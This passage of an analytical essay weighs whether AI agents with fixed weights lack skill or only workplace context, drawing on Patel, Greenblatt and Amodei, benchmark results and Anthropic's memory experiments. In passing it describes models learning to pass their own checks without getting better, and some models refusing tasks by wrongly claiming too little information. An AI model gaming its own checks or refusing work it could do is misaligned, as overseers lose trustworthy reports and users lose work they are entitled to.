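If all four are true, a frozen-weight agent can't gain much of what makes workers valuable, however good its notes are. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

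To conclude that agents lack skill, we also have to assume that they don't start with it. The saxophone students have never played, but the agent at the accounts desk may already be a competent bookkeeper when it starts.

### Why AI companies train in so many skills

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program lets a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppliers build practice environments for this, such as simulated web browsers or spreadsheets in which the AI has to build a financial model. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn such things at work, and that artificial general intelligence is not close if they won't.

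Patel considers two replies. One is that the companies need only build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how machines can learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. He also notes that the companies train models to make good PowerPoint slides, which an automated researcher doesn't need to do.

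The other reply is that it costs less to teach a skill once, in training, than to have every customer teach it again. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to the company. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains many such small tasks, so building a training process for each would cost more than it saved.

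The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests. A company that expected models to be able to learn at work three years from now would still teach them spreadsheets today, because customers want to use the models today. So the spending suggests only that companies don't expect this kind of learning within a year or two. The spending also weakens his case from June, since an agent doesn't need to learn at work what it has already learned in training.

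The macrophage example is harder to answer. Recognising the cell is a skill, but how one laboratory's slides look is context that would be hard to put into words. A biologist from another laboratory could presumably learn this from a few dozen labelled slides. A model might be able to do the same with labelled slides in its context window, without custom training.

### How much of a worker's value comes from the job

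Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to the June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, and doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought something else was holding models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, he said agents could not yet match what a person could do in three hours, because they were bad at acting as agents or generally confused.

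Agents have since passed three hours on software tests because providers released new weights, not because the agents practiced at any particular company. This supports Greenblatt on this example, but it is weaker evidence about what limits agents on companies' own work, where their success rates are much lower.

Patel's phrase "on the job" also covers two periods. Over a career, people learn most of a trade by practising it, and an agent may get something comparable from its training. In the first months with a new employer, an experienced worker learns mostly context. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site wrote that expert salespeople who sell to large companies often take 12 to 24 months to become fully effective at a new employer. The reader gave no data, but share analysts who changed banks showed a similar pattern.

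One example in Patel's December essay is awkward for his argument. To show that AI models' slow spread isn't just the usual slowness of new technology, he quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asked how highly skilled, experienced immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately. If they are useful immediately, much of their value must come from skill they brought with them. Patel could answer that they also learn their new jobs quickly. That may be true, but then the speed of learning matters more than the amount.

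### What the podcast tools were missing

When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote each paragraph himself and showed the model what he had written. Its suggestions then became good, which suggests that it could already write good paragraphs but lacked context about what he wanted. Within a session, an agent gets examples and corrections as well as instructions, and it can learn from them without any change to its weights.

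The model lost this understanding of his taste when the session ended, because the provider had not put it into the weights. Providers have a safety reason for not updating the weights, as well as a financial one. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if a model updated every time it got feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist.

Patel doubts that a summary can preserve what a session taught. He found that Claude Code, a coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because the summary had left out the reason for it. But the reason would have fit in one sentence, so this knowledge could have been written down. He also found that adjusting a model's standing instructions produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in his human editors. But four rewritten paragraphs are short enough to save and load in full, and they might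 help the model more than a description of his style.

Finding clips is a better example of missing skill. An editor has to guess what an audience will like, and each episode is new. Patel's editors improved by noticing small things and thinking hard about what worked. Even with a list of past clips and their view counts, an editor would still need judgment to choose the next clip.

### How far the saxophone resembles office work

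Playing the saxophone depends on the lips, breath and fingers. Collins called this kind of skill somatic tacit knowledge, and hardly any of the analyst's work requires it. The students are also complete beginners who, like the pupil being shown how to swim, can't yet carry out the steps in the notes.

Suppose the notes went instead to a series of professional saxophonists, each of whom played one concert with the same band. They would probably need little more than notes on the tempos, who takes which solo and how the singer likes to end a song. So the example supports Patel only if the agent is like a beginner at the work it has to do.

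In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) distinguishes knowledge from information and argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a 35-year-old expert. In the comments, he gives a version of the example that doesn't involve a body. He imagines a model whose training data contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. The model is given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail to answer them.

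His reason is that a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. If a field needs more of these steps than the model has layers, the model can't get through them in one pass, and on the next pass it starts reading the textbook again with the same weights. A student who spent weeks on the same book would find the early chapters easy by the time she reached the later ones, because her brain would have changed.

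A commenter replied that models can get around this limit by writing. A model could work out part of the idea, write an explanation suited to its own way of reading, and use that explanation on the next pass. Reinforcement learning might teach it to do this well. Byrnes answered that the explanation is just another textbook, and that no textbook is good enough for a reader who can't change. Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes cites indirect evidence, such as the billions companies spend on training data and models' trouble with unusual private codebases, but both could have other explanations.

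Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies mainly to fields that are new to the model. He makes a similar point about software, saying that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. Reading that much would take about 100 years, day and night. Accounts payable is an old occupation with a large literature, so an agent doing the analyst's job would rarely need an idea missing from its training. An agent in a research laboratory might need one more often.

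### What a model needs from practice

Practice made the analyst faster, freed her attention, taught her to tell similar cases apart and improved how she weighed conflicting signs. A model does not need all of these improvements.

The agent is already faster than she is at matching statements. It may waste time every morning working out how this ledger is organised, but a note or a saved script would fix that.

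The attention that practice frees also matters less for the agent, because its context window can hold the instructions, the statement and the supplier's history together. But the model may not use everything in a large window well, as the experiment with Manchu and Kalamang showed.

Whether an agent can already tell similar cases apart depends on the case. Any bookkeeping course covers the difference between a rounding error and an exchange-rate difference, so the model has probably learned it. It probably hasn't learned what a normal invoice from one particular joiner looks like, but the agent could compare a new invoice with twenty old ones if someone gives it access to them and it thinks to look.

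Models seem weakest at weighing conflicting signs. Another reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested asking o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, to adapt a Latin textbook chapter that prepares students to read Caesar so that it prepares them for Pliny instead. The reader found that o3 did not understand why the chapter was laid out as it was, for example which words needed explaining and how often to repeat them. The model had the whole chapter and the instructions, so missing context does not explain the failure. Newer models may do better.

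The analyst's twelve weeks may not have taught her much about judging fraud either, since she gets so little feedback on it. An agent trained on thousands of documented cases could be better at it than she is. Practice is more likely to have improved her sense of when to escalate.

### Whether people and models learn in different ways

Patel thinks reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for the way people learn. His editors did not need anyone to build a practice environment for each part of their job. Greenblatt replied that people probably learn at work by something like reinforcement learning. They notice from the result or a colleague's comment that something went well or badly, and their brains adjust. A developer could train an AI on the same signals.

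In his view current models are worse at this in two respects, and both are matters of degree:

- They are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for work that they judge to be good. A model may then learn to produce work that passes its own check without being any better.
- They learn less from each experience, which researchers call lower sample efficiency.

Greenblatt uses a rough calculation to show how far apart people and models are on sample efficiency. He estimates that a human lifetime takes about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, or about 3,300 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each experience as the best people do, with about as much computation as a brain uses, a run of that size should produce something vastly superhuman. So models either learn less from each experience or need more computation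 to learn as much.

Even if models differ from people only in how much practice they need, a single job may not provide enough. The analyst became fast after about sixty reconciliations in twelve weeks. If a model needed 6,000 to improve as much, her job would take 23 years to supply them. A hundred similar companies could supply them in twelve weeks. Pooling their reconciliations would work for skill, because matching a statement is much the same task everywhere, but it would not help with context, because other companies' reconciliations contain nothing about her finance director.

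In his December essay, Patel reports a suggestion of this kind from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a shared model, which would train on it in batches. Each agent would consist of what Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, called "the cognitive core", plus what it needed for its own job.

Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use. This is a strong reply to the claim that models can't learn as editors do, but it doesn't apply to agents with fixed weights, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Greenblatt also expected AI companies to make up for poor sample efficiency by using more data and computation and by training a model once and running many copies. He thought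 they would probably automate AI research fully before any model matched the best people at learning on the job.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, also replied to the June essay. He expected companies to add weekly, and eventually daily, fine-tuning on real work. He estimated a 50% chance of flexible learning at work by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date.

### Long memory and the first day on the job

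The commentator Vladimir Nesov separates two things that people call continual learning. One is something like an endless context window that stays reliable as it fills up. The other would solve the "first day on the job" problem by making the agent good at the unusual things its own job involves. Nesov thought the long window was likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, but that the second would need reinforcement learning aimed at the obscure matters a particular agent deals with.

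At the accounts desk, an agent with an unlimited context window would never forget the supplier codes or the month-end freeze, and it could look back at all sixty reconciliations. On Nesov's view, it would still be worse than a person at developing the special skills the job needed, so in week twelve it would have all that context but roughly the same skill as on its first day.

Window size is not the main obstacle over twelve weeks. If the analyst reads and writes about 40,000 tokens a day, sixty working days come to 2.4 million tokens, and some models already have windows of more than a million. But a reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site, who has worked on long context windows for almost three years, estimated that a software engineer's whole career would need a window about a million times larger than current ones. This reader thinks in-context learning over a career is still the best way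 to give models human-like learning, but says that windows are too short, long ones cost too much to use, and extra examples soon stop helping.

The last of these matters most for skill. People also gain less from each additional case, as the analyst's reconciliation times show, so a flattening curve alone does not prove that in-context learning differs from practice. We would need to know how good the model is when it stops improving, and whether it has improved on new kinds of cases as well as ones that resemble its examples.

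### How the positions changed in 2026

In August 2026, Patel repeated the saxophone example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, this time with an endless line of students who each write notes for the next. He still holds that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people if it only writes notes from one session to the next. But he also says that replacing an AI that had learned at work would be like firing an employee with "months of context" on the organisation. That would mean losing context as well as skill, so his argument doesn't depend entirely on agents lacking practice.

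In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He had seen agents complete software projects that would take a person months, which they could do because the results were easy to check. An agent writes a set of tests, then corrects its program until every test passes. The tests give it quick, clear feedback within a single task, while its weights stay the same.

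He found that models were much weaker where they could not check their work in this way. He reports that their "taste" and "judgment" are quite bad in many fields and are improving much more slowly than their general ability as agents. On his own small research projects, poor judgment had become the biggest obstacle. The agents often made mistakes that were obvious to someone who knew little about the project, which suggests that they lacked skill rather than context. They were also not very good at using advice, so better notes might not help them much.

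This brings him closer to Patel's view of what agents lack, but he disagrees about where it will come from. He thinks judgment improves mainly through the initial training on text or through reinforcement learning in the relevant field. His evidence is one researcher's experience, but it is consistent with METR's November tests, in which models designed poor AI evaluations.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. He and Khurram Javed argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience. Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Their new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously, so both have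 an interest in the answer.

People with a commercial interest in weight updates do not always believe that agents lack skill. Jessy Lin of Engram, a company that trains its models continuously, says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that the bottleneck is not really raw intelligence. She says models need to understand new and changing situations, such as a particular job, and she wants to put that understanding into the weights. Weight updates could store context as well as skill, so an agent's improvement after an update does not show which one it lacked.

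### What would show that the argument is wrong

Any of these results would count against it:

- A frozen-weight agent with its own notes keeps improving for twelve weeks on new kinds of cases, and improves about as much as a person who handles the same work. Written records would then be passing on skill, at least to a reader like this one.
- A frozen-weight agent with a complete file on the company does as well as experienced staff from its first day, including on work that nobody can check automatically. It would then have no shortage of skill for practice to make up.
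- A model that has never met a field learns it from textbooks in its context window and solves problems that the books do not cover. This would answer Byrnes, and would matter most for work that needs new ideas.
- After six months, a frozen-weight video editor understands Patel's preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. This is nearly his own test, except that he does not require the weights to stay fixed.

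The argument would gain support if an agent's notes stopped helping well before it reached a person's level, and weight updates from the same experience improved it further on new cases. Researchers have begun to test skill files and to compare notes with weight updates. The agent has to keep the same model throughout any such test, because if it improves after the provider releases a new model in week six, the improvement may have nothing to do with its experience on the job.

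## The argument that agents lack context, not skill

People who think notes will be enough expect a frozen-weight agent with a good file on the company to do as well as experienced staff. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training already gives models the general skills that a job needs.
2. What models lack is private to the workplace.
3. Somebody can record it, either the staff or the agent itself.
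4. A model that reads the record will use it.

If all four are true, the accounts-payable agent needs no weight updates. At the end of each task it saves a few short notes to load into every later session, and longer documentation to search when needed. People hold too little in mind at once to work this way, so a lasting lesson has to change their brains.

If the short notes grow by 1,000 tokens per working day and the agent keeps half of a million-token context window free for them, they fit for 500 working days, or about two years. By then the provider will have released several new models, each of which can take over and condense the notes. The agent would get its context from the notes and any new skill from the new weights.

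### Why Amodei thinks fixed weights may be enough

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defended much of this argument to Patel in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He accepted that models need far more data than people do, and placed training somewhere between human evolution and learning on the spot. He said in-context learning is like learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term".

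Patel asked again why companies spend so much on practice environments. Amodei answered that Anthropic does not try to cover every skill. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on a narrow range of fiction and did badly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on text from across the internet and could do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, though not very well. Amodei expects practice on a wide enough range of tasks to have the same effect.

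If he is right, the spending on practice environments is no evidence that models will lack general skill. His one fundamental doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He says models already carry over a good deal of skill from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. But METR and Greenblatt found models weakest on the uncheckable ones, so the first premise is least secure where the work needs judgment.

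Amodei supported the second premise with evidence from programming. He said that people seldom complain that coding agents are unfamiliar with a company's code. A new engineer might need six months to understand it, whereas a model reads it into its context window. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code records so much of what a programmer needs to know. The accounts desk's ledger, by contrast, records every payment but not what the finance director thinks of rounded figures.

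They also discussed Patel's video editors. Amodei expected an agent to do the job by getting context from earlier interviews, audience reactions, the history of edits, and questions to Patel and his staff. But he also said that models had to become much better at operating a computer, which is a skill. Their scores on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. He guessed that an AI editor as good as a human one with six months' experience was one to three years away, and put this at about 50/50.

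He concluded that trained skill and in-context learning "may just be enough", and he thought Anthropic had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway. Anthropic sells models with fixed weights, so he has an interest in such models being enough.

### Unwritten knowledge in software projects

Patel answered Amodei's point about code with METR's 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI tools were allowed, but afterwards believed the tools had made them faster.

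METR thought one likely cause was that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the projects. For example, a line of code may look redundant but be there because some users still have old files. Someone who has maintained the project for years remembers this, but a model that has read every line of the code lacks that information. So even in programming, the written record can leave out important context.

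The trial doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing context. METR listed other likely causes, including the tools' unreliability, and correcting careless code takes time however much the AI knows about the project. The result is also out of date, since the tools were from early 2025. METR's later data suggested that some of the same programmers had become faster with AI, but METR did not trust the estimate, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do any tasks without it. Amodei told Patel that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous. He put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

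### Learning an unfamiliar database

Two benchmarks share the abbreviation CL-bench but test different premises. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an AI system gets better over a series of related tasks, which requires finding out facts and keeping them. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use documents that contain everything they need.

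In one of Asawa and colleagues' six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The researchers made the database confusing on purpose. They abbreviated the column names, and they stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent may run up to 15 searches before each answer. Its score for a correct answer is

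1 − (searches used ÷ 15),

and a wrong answer scores zero. Someone who knows the database can answer many questions after one search, and a newcomer has to look around first. The agent lacks context here, and the facts are easy to write down.

The researchers ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every question. They then worked out how much of the possible improvement it had achieved:

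gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.6, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history kept in its context window, averaged a gain of 25.4% over the six tasks. When the same model kept a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 7.8% with a notepad, but it did as well as with the full history when a separate program picked out facts and retrieved them. Writing notes therefore often lost something that the full history contained.

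In another task, the agent fixed 19 bugs in two open-source projects, and its score depended on how few steps it took. The best system did about as well without its history as with it. A model may be able to find its way around a small project so quickly that it hardly needs to remember it, as Amodei's argument about code would predict. Or the system may have failed to learn anything reusable from the earlier bugs.

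#### Anthropic's test with newer models

In *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, Anthropic used the database task to test its own models' notes. It studied several forms of external memory, including logs of past sessions, notes and a wiki-like collection of linked pages. It also studied a process it calls dreaming, in which a model uses idle time between sessions to reread the logs, correct the notes and reorganise them.

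Scores on the database task were much higher with memory, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 53% |

The last column applies Asawa and colleagues' formula. In their own tests, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had a gain of 43.6% on this task. If Anthropic ran the task the same way, newer models may be better at using what they have found out. If every answer was correct, Opus 5.5 needed about five searches per question without memory and between two and three with it.

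Anthropic also looked at the notes the models wrote. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports that Sonnet 4.6 stored guesses it had not verified. Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole process of getting an answer wrong, working out why, testing the explanation and saving a rule. Its notes contained tested rules, earlier answers and warnings about traps. Asawa and colleagues had seen a weakness like Sonnet 4.6's in systems that kept a wrong first impression of the database even after being marked wrong.

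Checking a guess before recording it is a skill, and a model that does so writes better notes. The older models therefore lacked good context partly because their judgment was weaker. That judgment improved when Anthropic released new weights, as one would expect from both the first premise and the plan to rely on new releases.

### Deciding what is worth a note

Anthropic's experiments with the video game *Pokémon Red* suggest that longer notes are not necessarily better. The player collects badges by beating a series of opponents, and Anthropic gave each model a folder to write in. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* compares two models after about 10,000 steps:

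| Model | Files | Characters of notes | Badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 413 | Nearly 1 million | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10 | About 43,000 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7, an early 2025 model, often created a new file for each battle, object and character. Most of these notes were soon out of date, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5, from June 2026, left out anything it could read from the screen, such as its money or its position on the map. It recorded strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out, which it would otherwise have lost.

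The accounts agent has the same choice about what to write down. A note of a supplier's balance soon goes out of date, and the agent can look up the current balance at any time. A note that a phone call to the supplier's warehouse settles most disputes is more useful, because the agent can't look that up.

However, the comparison doesn't show that shorter notes caused the better result. Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have played better even without notes. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic described one game per model, which is not a statistical comparison. Fable 5 may also have needed fewer notes because it already knew the game. In *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger qingze found that Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item in a related Pokémon game 141 turns before the game had shown it, apparently from memorised walkthroughs.

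Anthropic's models also did better when they could decide what to record. 杨 reports that telling them to record only their failures reduced the benefit of memory. A company that gives its agent a strict template for notes may also reduce that benefit, at least with a strong model.

### Turning 350,000 documents into a wiki

An established company has plenty of records, but nobody has read them all. Anthropic tried to make one such collection usable, consisting of about 350,000 internal documents (roughly 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. The analyst, who might read and write 40,000 tokens a day, would need 42 years to get through them.

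Agents running on Opus 5 wrote, corrected and extended a wiki over 128 sessions. Anthropic then had the model answer 25 questions and scored how many of the grading criteria its answers met, which Qubit reports as follows:

- With only the wiki, the score was 13% early on and 48% by the end.
- With only a search tool, it was 53%.
- With both, it was 61%, and the model used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than with search alone.

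The wiki helped most when a question needed several sources. In another Anthropic test, on documents about company mergers, Claude answered 87% of such questions correctly with its wiki and 73% by searching the documents directly, according to Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026). The wiki brought no clear benefit on a task where a single document usually held the answer, and building and maintaining it took extra computation, according to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026).

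These results support the third premise. Agents can organise a company's written records so that later sessions find more in them, with no change to the weights. But even with the wiki and the search tool, the answers missed 39% of the criteria. Some of the required information may not have been in the documents, and the model may have missed or misread some that was.

Anthropic ran all these tests itself, on its own models, and has a commercial interest in showing that memory works. The Stainless test had only 25 questions, so the eight-point advantage over search alone could depend on a few of them. The experiments used different models, data and scoring, so their results cannot be combined into a general measure of how well memory works.

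### Having the facts and using them

Dou and colleagues' CL-bench gives models the documents they need, so they don't have to search for them. Experts wrote 500 sets of documents, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks based on them. They invented or altered the content, or took it from obscure or very recent sources, so that models could not rely on their training. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

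With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models were from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The scoring was also strict, because an answer had to meet every criterion and each task had 16.6 on average. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so GPT-5.1 probably met somewhat fewer than 92%. Strict scoring suits some office work, such as making payments, where a wrong account number makes the payment fail even if the amount is right.

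In one task, set at an invented drone-delivery company, a user wanted to send hazardous material in gusty wind and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command and offered a safe plan instead. But the plan left out the required airspace request, even though the manual in the model's context window described the request. It also did not fill in the drone's number or the destination.

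Such mistakes were typical. GPT-5.1 ignored something relevant in the documents in more than half of its wrong answers and misapplied something in more than 60%, and many of those answers contained both errors. Stronger models ignored less, but all ten models misapplied the documents in at least 60% of their failures.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements in CL-bench back to their sources. Of these, 95.5% came from the task or its documents, most of them stated outright, and only 0.4% were impossible for models to derive. The rest were too short to judge. Twelve methods for helping a model work through the documents gave only limited gains over putting the full text into the context window. So missing information explains very few of the failures, which is a serious problem for the fourth premise.

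The results also suggest when a model is more likely to use what it reads:

- Models did much better at finding and applying explicit legal provisions than at advising on a messy legal case, where they had to weigh the evidence and work out whose interests mattered. All the models solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved legal provisions and regulations. For Qwen 3 Max, the gap between the two kinds of legal work was more than 25 percentage points.
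- They did worst when they had to find a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment, solving about 12%.
- All the models did worse as the documents got longer. Between the shortest and the longest, Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 percentage points.

Amodei told Patel that models can get worse in long windows if a provider trains them on shorter ones, and that this is an engineering problem. More training may well fix it, but would not obviously fix the difference between applying a provision and advising on a case, because both kinds of legal task give the model the relevant law. One would expect this difference if the models could follow a written rule about escalation but had trouble with the invoice that no rule settles.

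Asawa and colleagues found a similar weakness in a task about an invented disease. The agent received five studies one after another, each with its own biases and names for the same measurements, and had to estimate patients' survival. Experts judged that an agent could learn the pattern by combining the studies, but no system did. Chance correlations seem to have misled the systems. They had access to their earlier findings, so what they lacked was the ability to weigh one biased study against another.

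### How a fact fails to reach the work

An agent that uses every correct fact it is given can still fail if its records are wrong or incomplete. To find out whether that happened, the company can give the agent the right fact and run the task again. If the agent now succeeds, it lacked context. But it may also have shown poor judgment, if it had a fair chance to find the fact or doubt the records.

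| What went wrong | Example at the accounts desk | What the agent lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the fact down | No document explains why the joiner is paid on Fridays | Context |
| The agent did not ask | It pays an unusual invoice without phoning anyone | Judgment, if something looked odd |
| It did not retrieve the note | The note on duplicate invoices is in a file it never opens | Context if the files are badly organised, judgment if it never thought to look |
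| The note was wrong | The file names the wrong live entry for the haulage firm | Context, then judgment if the payments keep bouncing |
| The note went stale | The threshold is now £3,000 | Context, then judgment if there were signs of the change |

#### Facts that nobody wrote down or asked for

Some facts go unwritten because people discover them only by doing the work. A team can write its coding standards in advance, but it may learn only during a project that a set of customer scores is correct even though it looks wrong. *ArcticMem* (2026), from the data company Snowflake, describes a memory system that extracts such discoveries from successful sessions of the company's coding agent and offers them to later ones. In Snowflake's own test, the agent's pass rate rose from 47% to 73%. It improved on five of seven tasks and did about the same or slightly worse on the other two.

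This records some unwritten knowledge without anyone having to write it down. But the software has to identify which sessions were successful. If the accounts agent pays a duplicate invoice and nobody complains, the session looks successful, and the agent may save a note that the supplier's two reference numbers are normal.

An agent could also ask people for the context it lacks, as Amodei's imagined video editor does. None of the tests described here measured whether agents ask the right questions at the right time. Dou and colleagues did find a few cases in which a model refused a task, usually because it claimed to have too little information, even though the documents contained everything it needed.

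#### Notes that the agent never opens

Software can load the most important notes automatically, but only a few. 杨 reports that too many use up tokens and make a model worse at following instructions, so the agent has to search for the rest. Better organisation helps. With the merger documents, the same kind of model did better with a wiki than with a search tool. That part of the problem is about context. But the agent will not search for a warning about duplicate invoices unless something makes it suspect there might be one.

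#### The building on the wrong side of the mountain

One of Anthropic's Pokémon runs went wrong because of a single false note. The player has to cross Mt. Moon through a cave with its entrance on the west side and its exit on the east. A building where the player can heal their Pokémon stands next to the entrance. Claude used the building as a landmark but recorded that it was on the east side, so whenever Claude left the building, it believed it had already crossed the mountain.

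The player can also step down from a ledge near the entrance but not climb back up. According to Qubit, Claude fell from it three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached Cerulean City on the far side. Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the same folder of notes. The model compared the notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found the mistake and corrected it. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

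The correct fact was enough, so the immediate problem was context. The model could also cross the cave, which is evidence that it had the skill. But the evidence that the note was wrong was already in the log, and three falls from the same ledge were a good reason to check. Claude found the error only when Anthropic had it review its notes, not while it was playing. A company can build such reviews into an agent's routine, which would make up for some of the missing judgment. Reviews use computation, so Anthropic suggests focusing them on notes that the agent uses a lot or that are likely to go out of date.

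#### A change that leaves the old answer in place

Asawa and colleagues built staleness into their database task by altering the database after question 20, as a company might when it moves to a new system. They split the dates of some reviews into separate year and month columns and deleted 30% of the original dates. They also added a column of updated prices for electronics and kept the old one.

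The missing dates signal to the agent that something has changed. The old price column is more dangerous, because yesterday's search still runs and returns a believable price that is now wrong. The agent could find the new column, but it has little reason to look for it if it trusts its note.

A changed approval threshold would cause the same trouble. If the finance manager announces it in an email that the agent never receives, the agent lacks context and could not work out the new figure by judgment alone. But if she has returned three £4,000 payments that week because they lacked a second signature, and the agent still follows its note of the old threshold, it already has all the facts it needs to doubt the note.

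## Written procedures as a substitute for practice

Patel's argument holds only if written instructions do not pass on skill, but developers are betting that they do. Anthropic published a format for skill files in October 2025, and Cursor, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and other products have adopted it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about two million such files in public collections, up from 37,000 in January 2026, although the total probably includes some duplicates. If the developers are right, an agent could load a good bookkeeper's procedure on its first morning and skip the sixty reconciliations.

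### What a skill file contains

A skill file is usually a folder with three layers. *SkillGrad* (2026), a paper on improving such files automatically, describes them as follows:

- A short description gives the file's name and when to use it.
- The main instructions contain the steps, examples and common mistakes.
- Further files hold scripts, templates and longer procedures for rare cases.

At first the agent sees only the descriptions. If one fits the task, the agent opens the main instructions, and it opens further files only when the instructions point to them. This saves room in the context window. The median length of the main instructions in Li and colleagues' sample is about 1,200 tokens. At that length, an agent with 200 skill files would need 240,000 tokens to load all the main instructions, but only 10,000 to read 200 descriptions of 50 tokens each.

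The analyst might write this one for reconciling statements:

```
Name: reconcile-statement
Use when: a supplier's monthly statement arrives.
Do not use for paying invoices.

A written procedure for reconciling supplier statements can have an AI agent start by running match.py on the statement and the ledger export. The script pairs lines by purchase order number and lists the rest. If the supplier's figure is higher than the company's, the agent looks for a credit note. If the supplier bills in a foreign currency and the difference is small, the agent recalculates at the invoice date's exchange rate. If two invoices share an order number, the agent holds the second one until the supplier confirms it.

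Matched and unmatched lines must add up to the statement total. Nothing may be posted in the last two working days of the month.

Escalate
- Take anything unusual to the finance manager.
```

| Part of the file | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| When to use it | The ordinary case | A supplier that has gone bankrupt, where the usual steps may be wrong |
| The script | Matching, done the same way every time | Lines where someone mistyped the order number |
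| Steps 2 to 4 | Distinctions she learned from practice | How small is "small", and which explanation to believe when two fit |
| Checks | A test for missing lines, and the month-end freeze, which is context | A padded bill that matches its order |
| Escalate | The fact that she escalates some cases | What counts as unusual |

An agent can run the script, match.py, without understanding it. The instruction "Look for a credit note" helps only a reader who knows where the company keeps credit notes. The last line is the least useful. She could add a list of signs, such as new bank details, but it would have the same limits as the neonatal nurses' list of cues.

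### Files written by people

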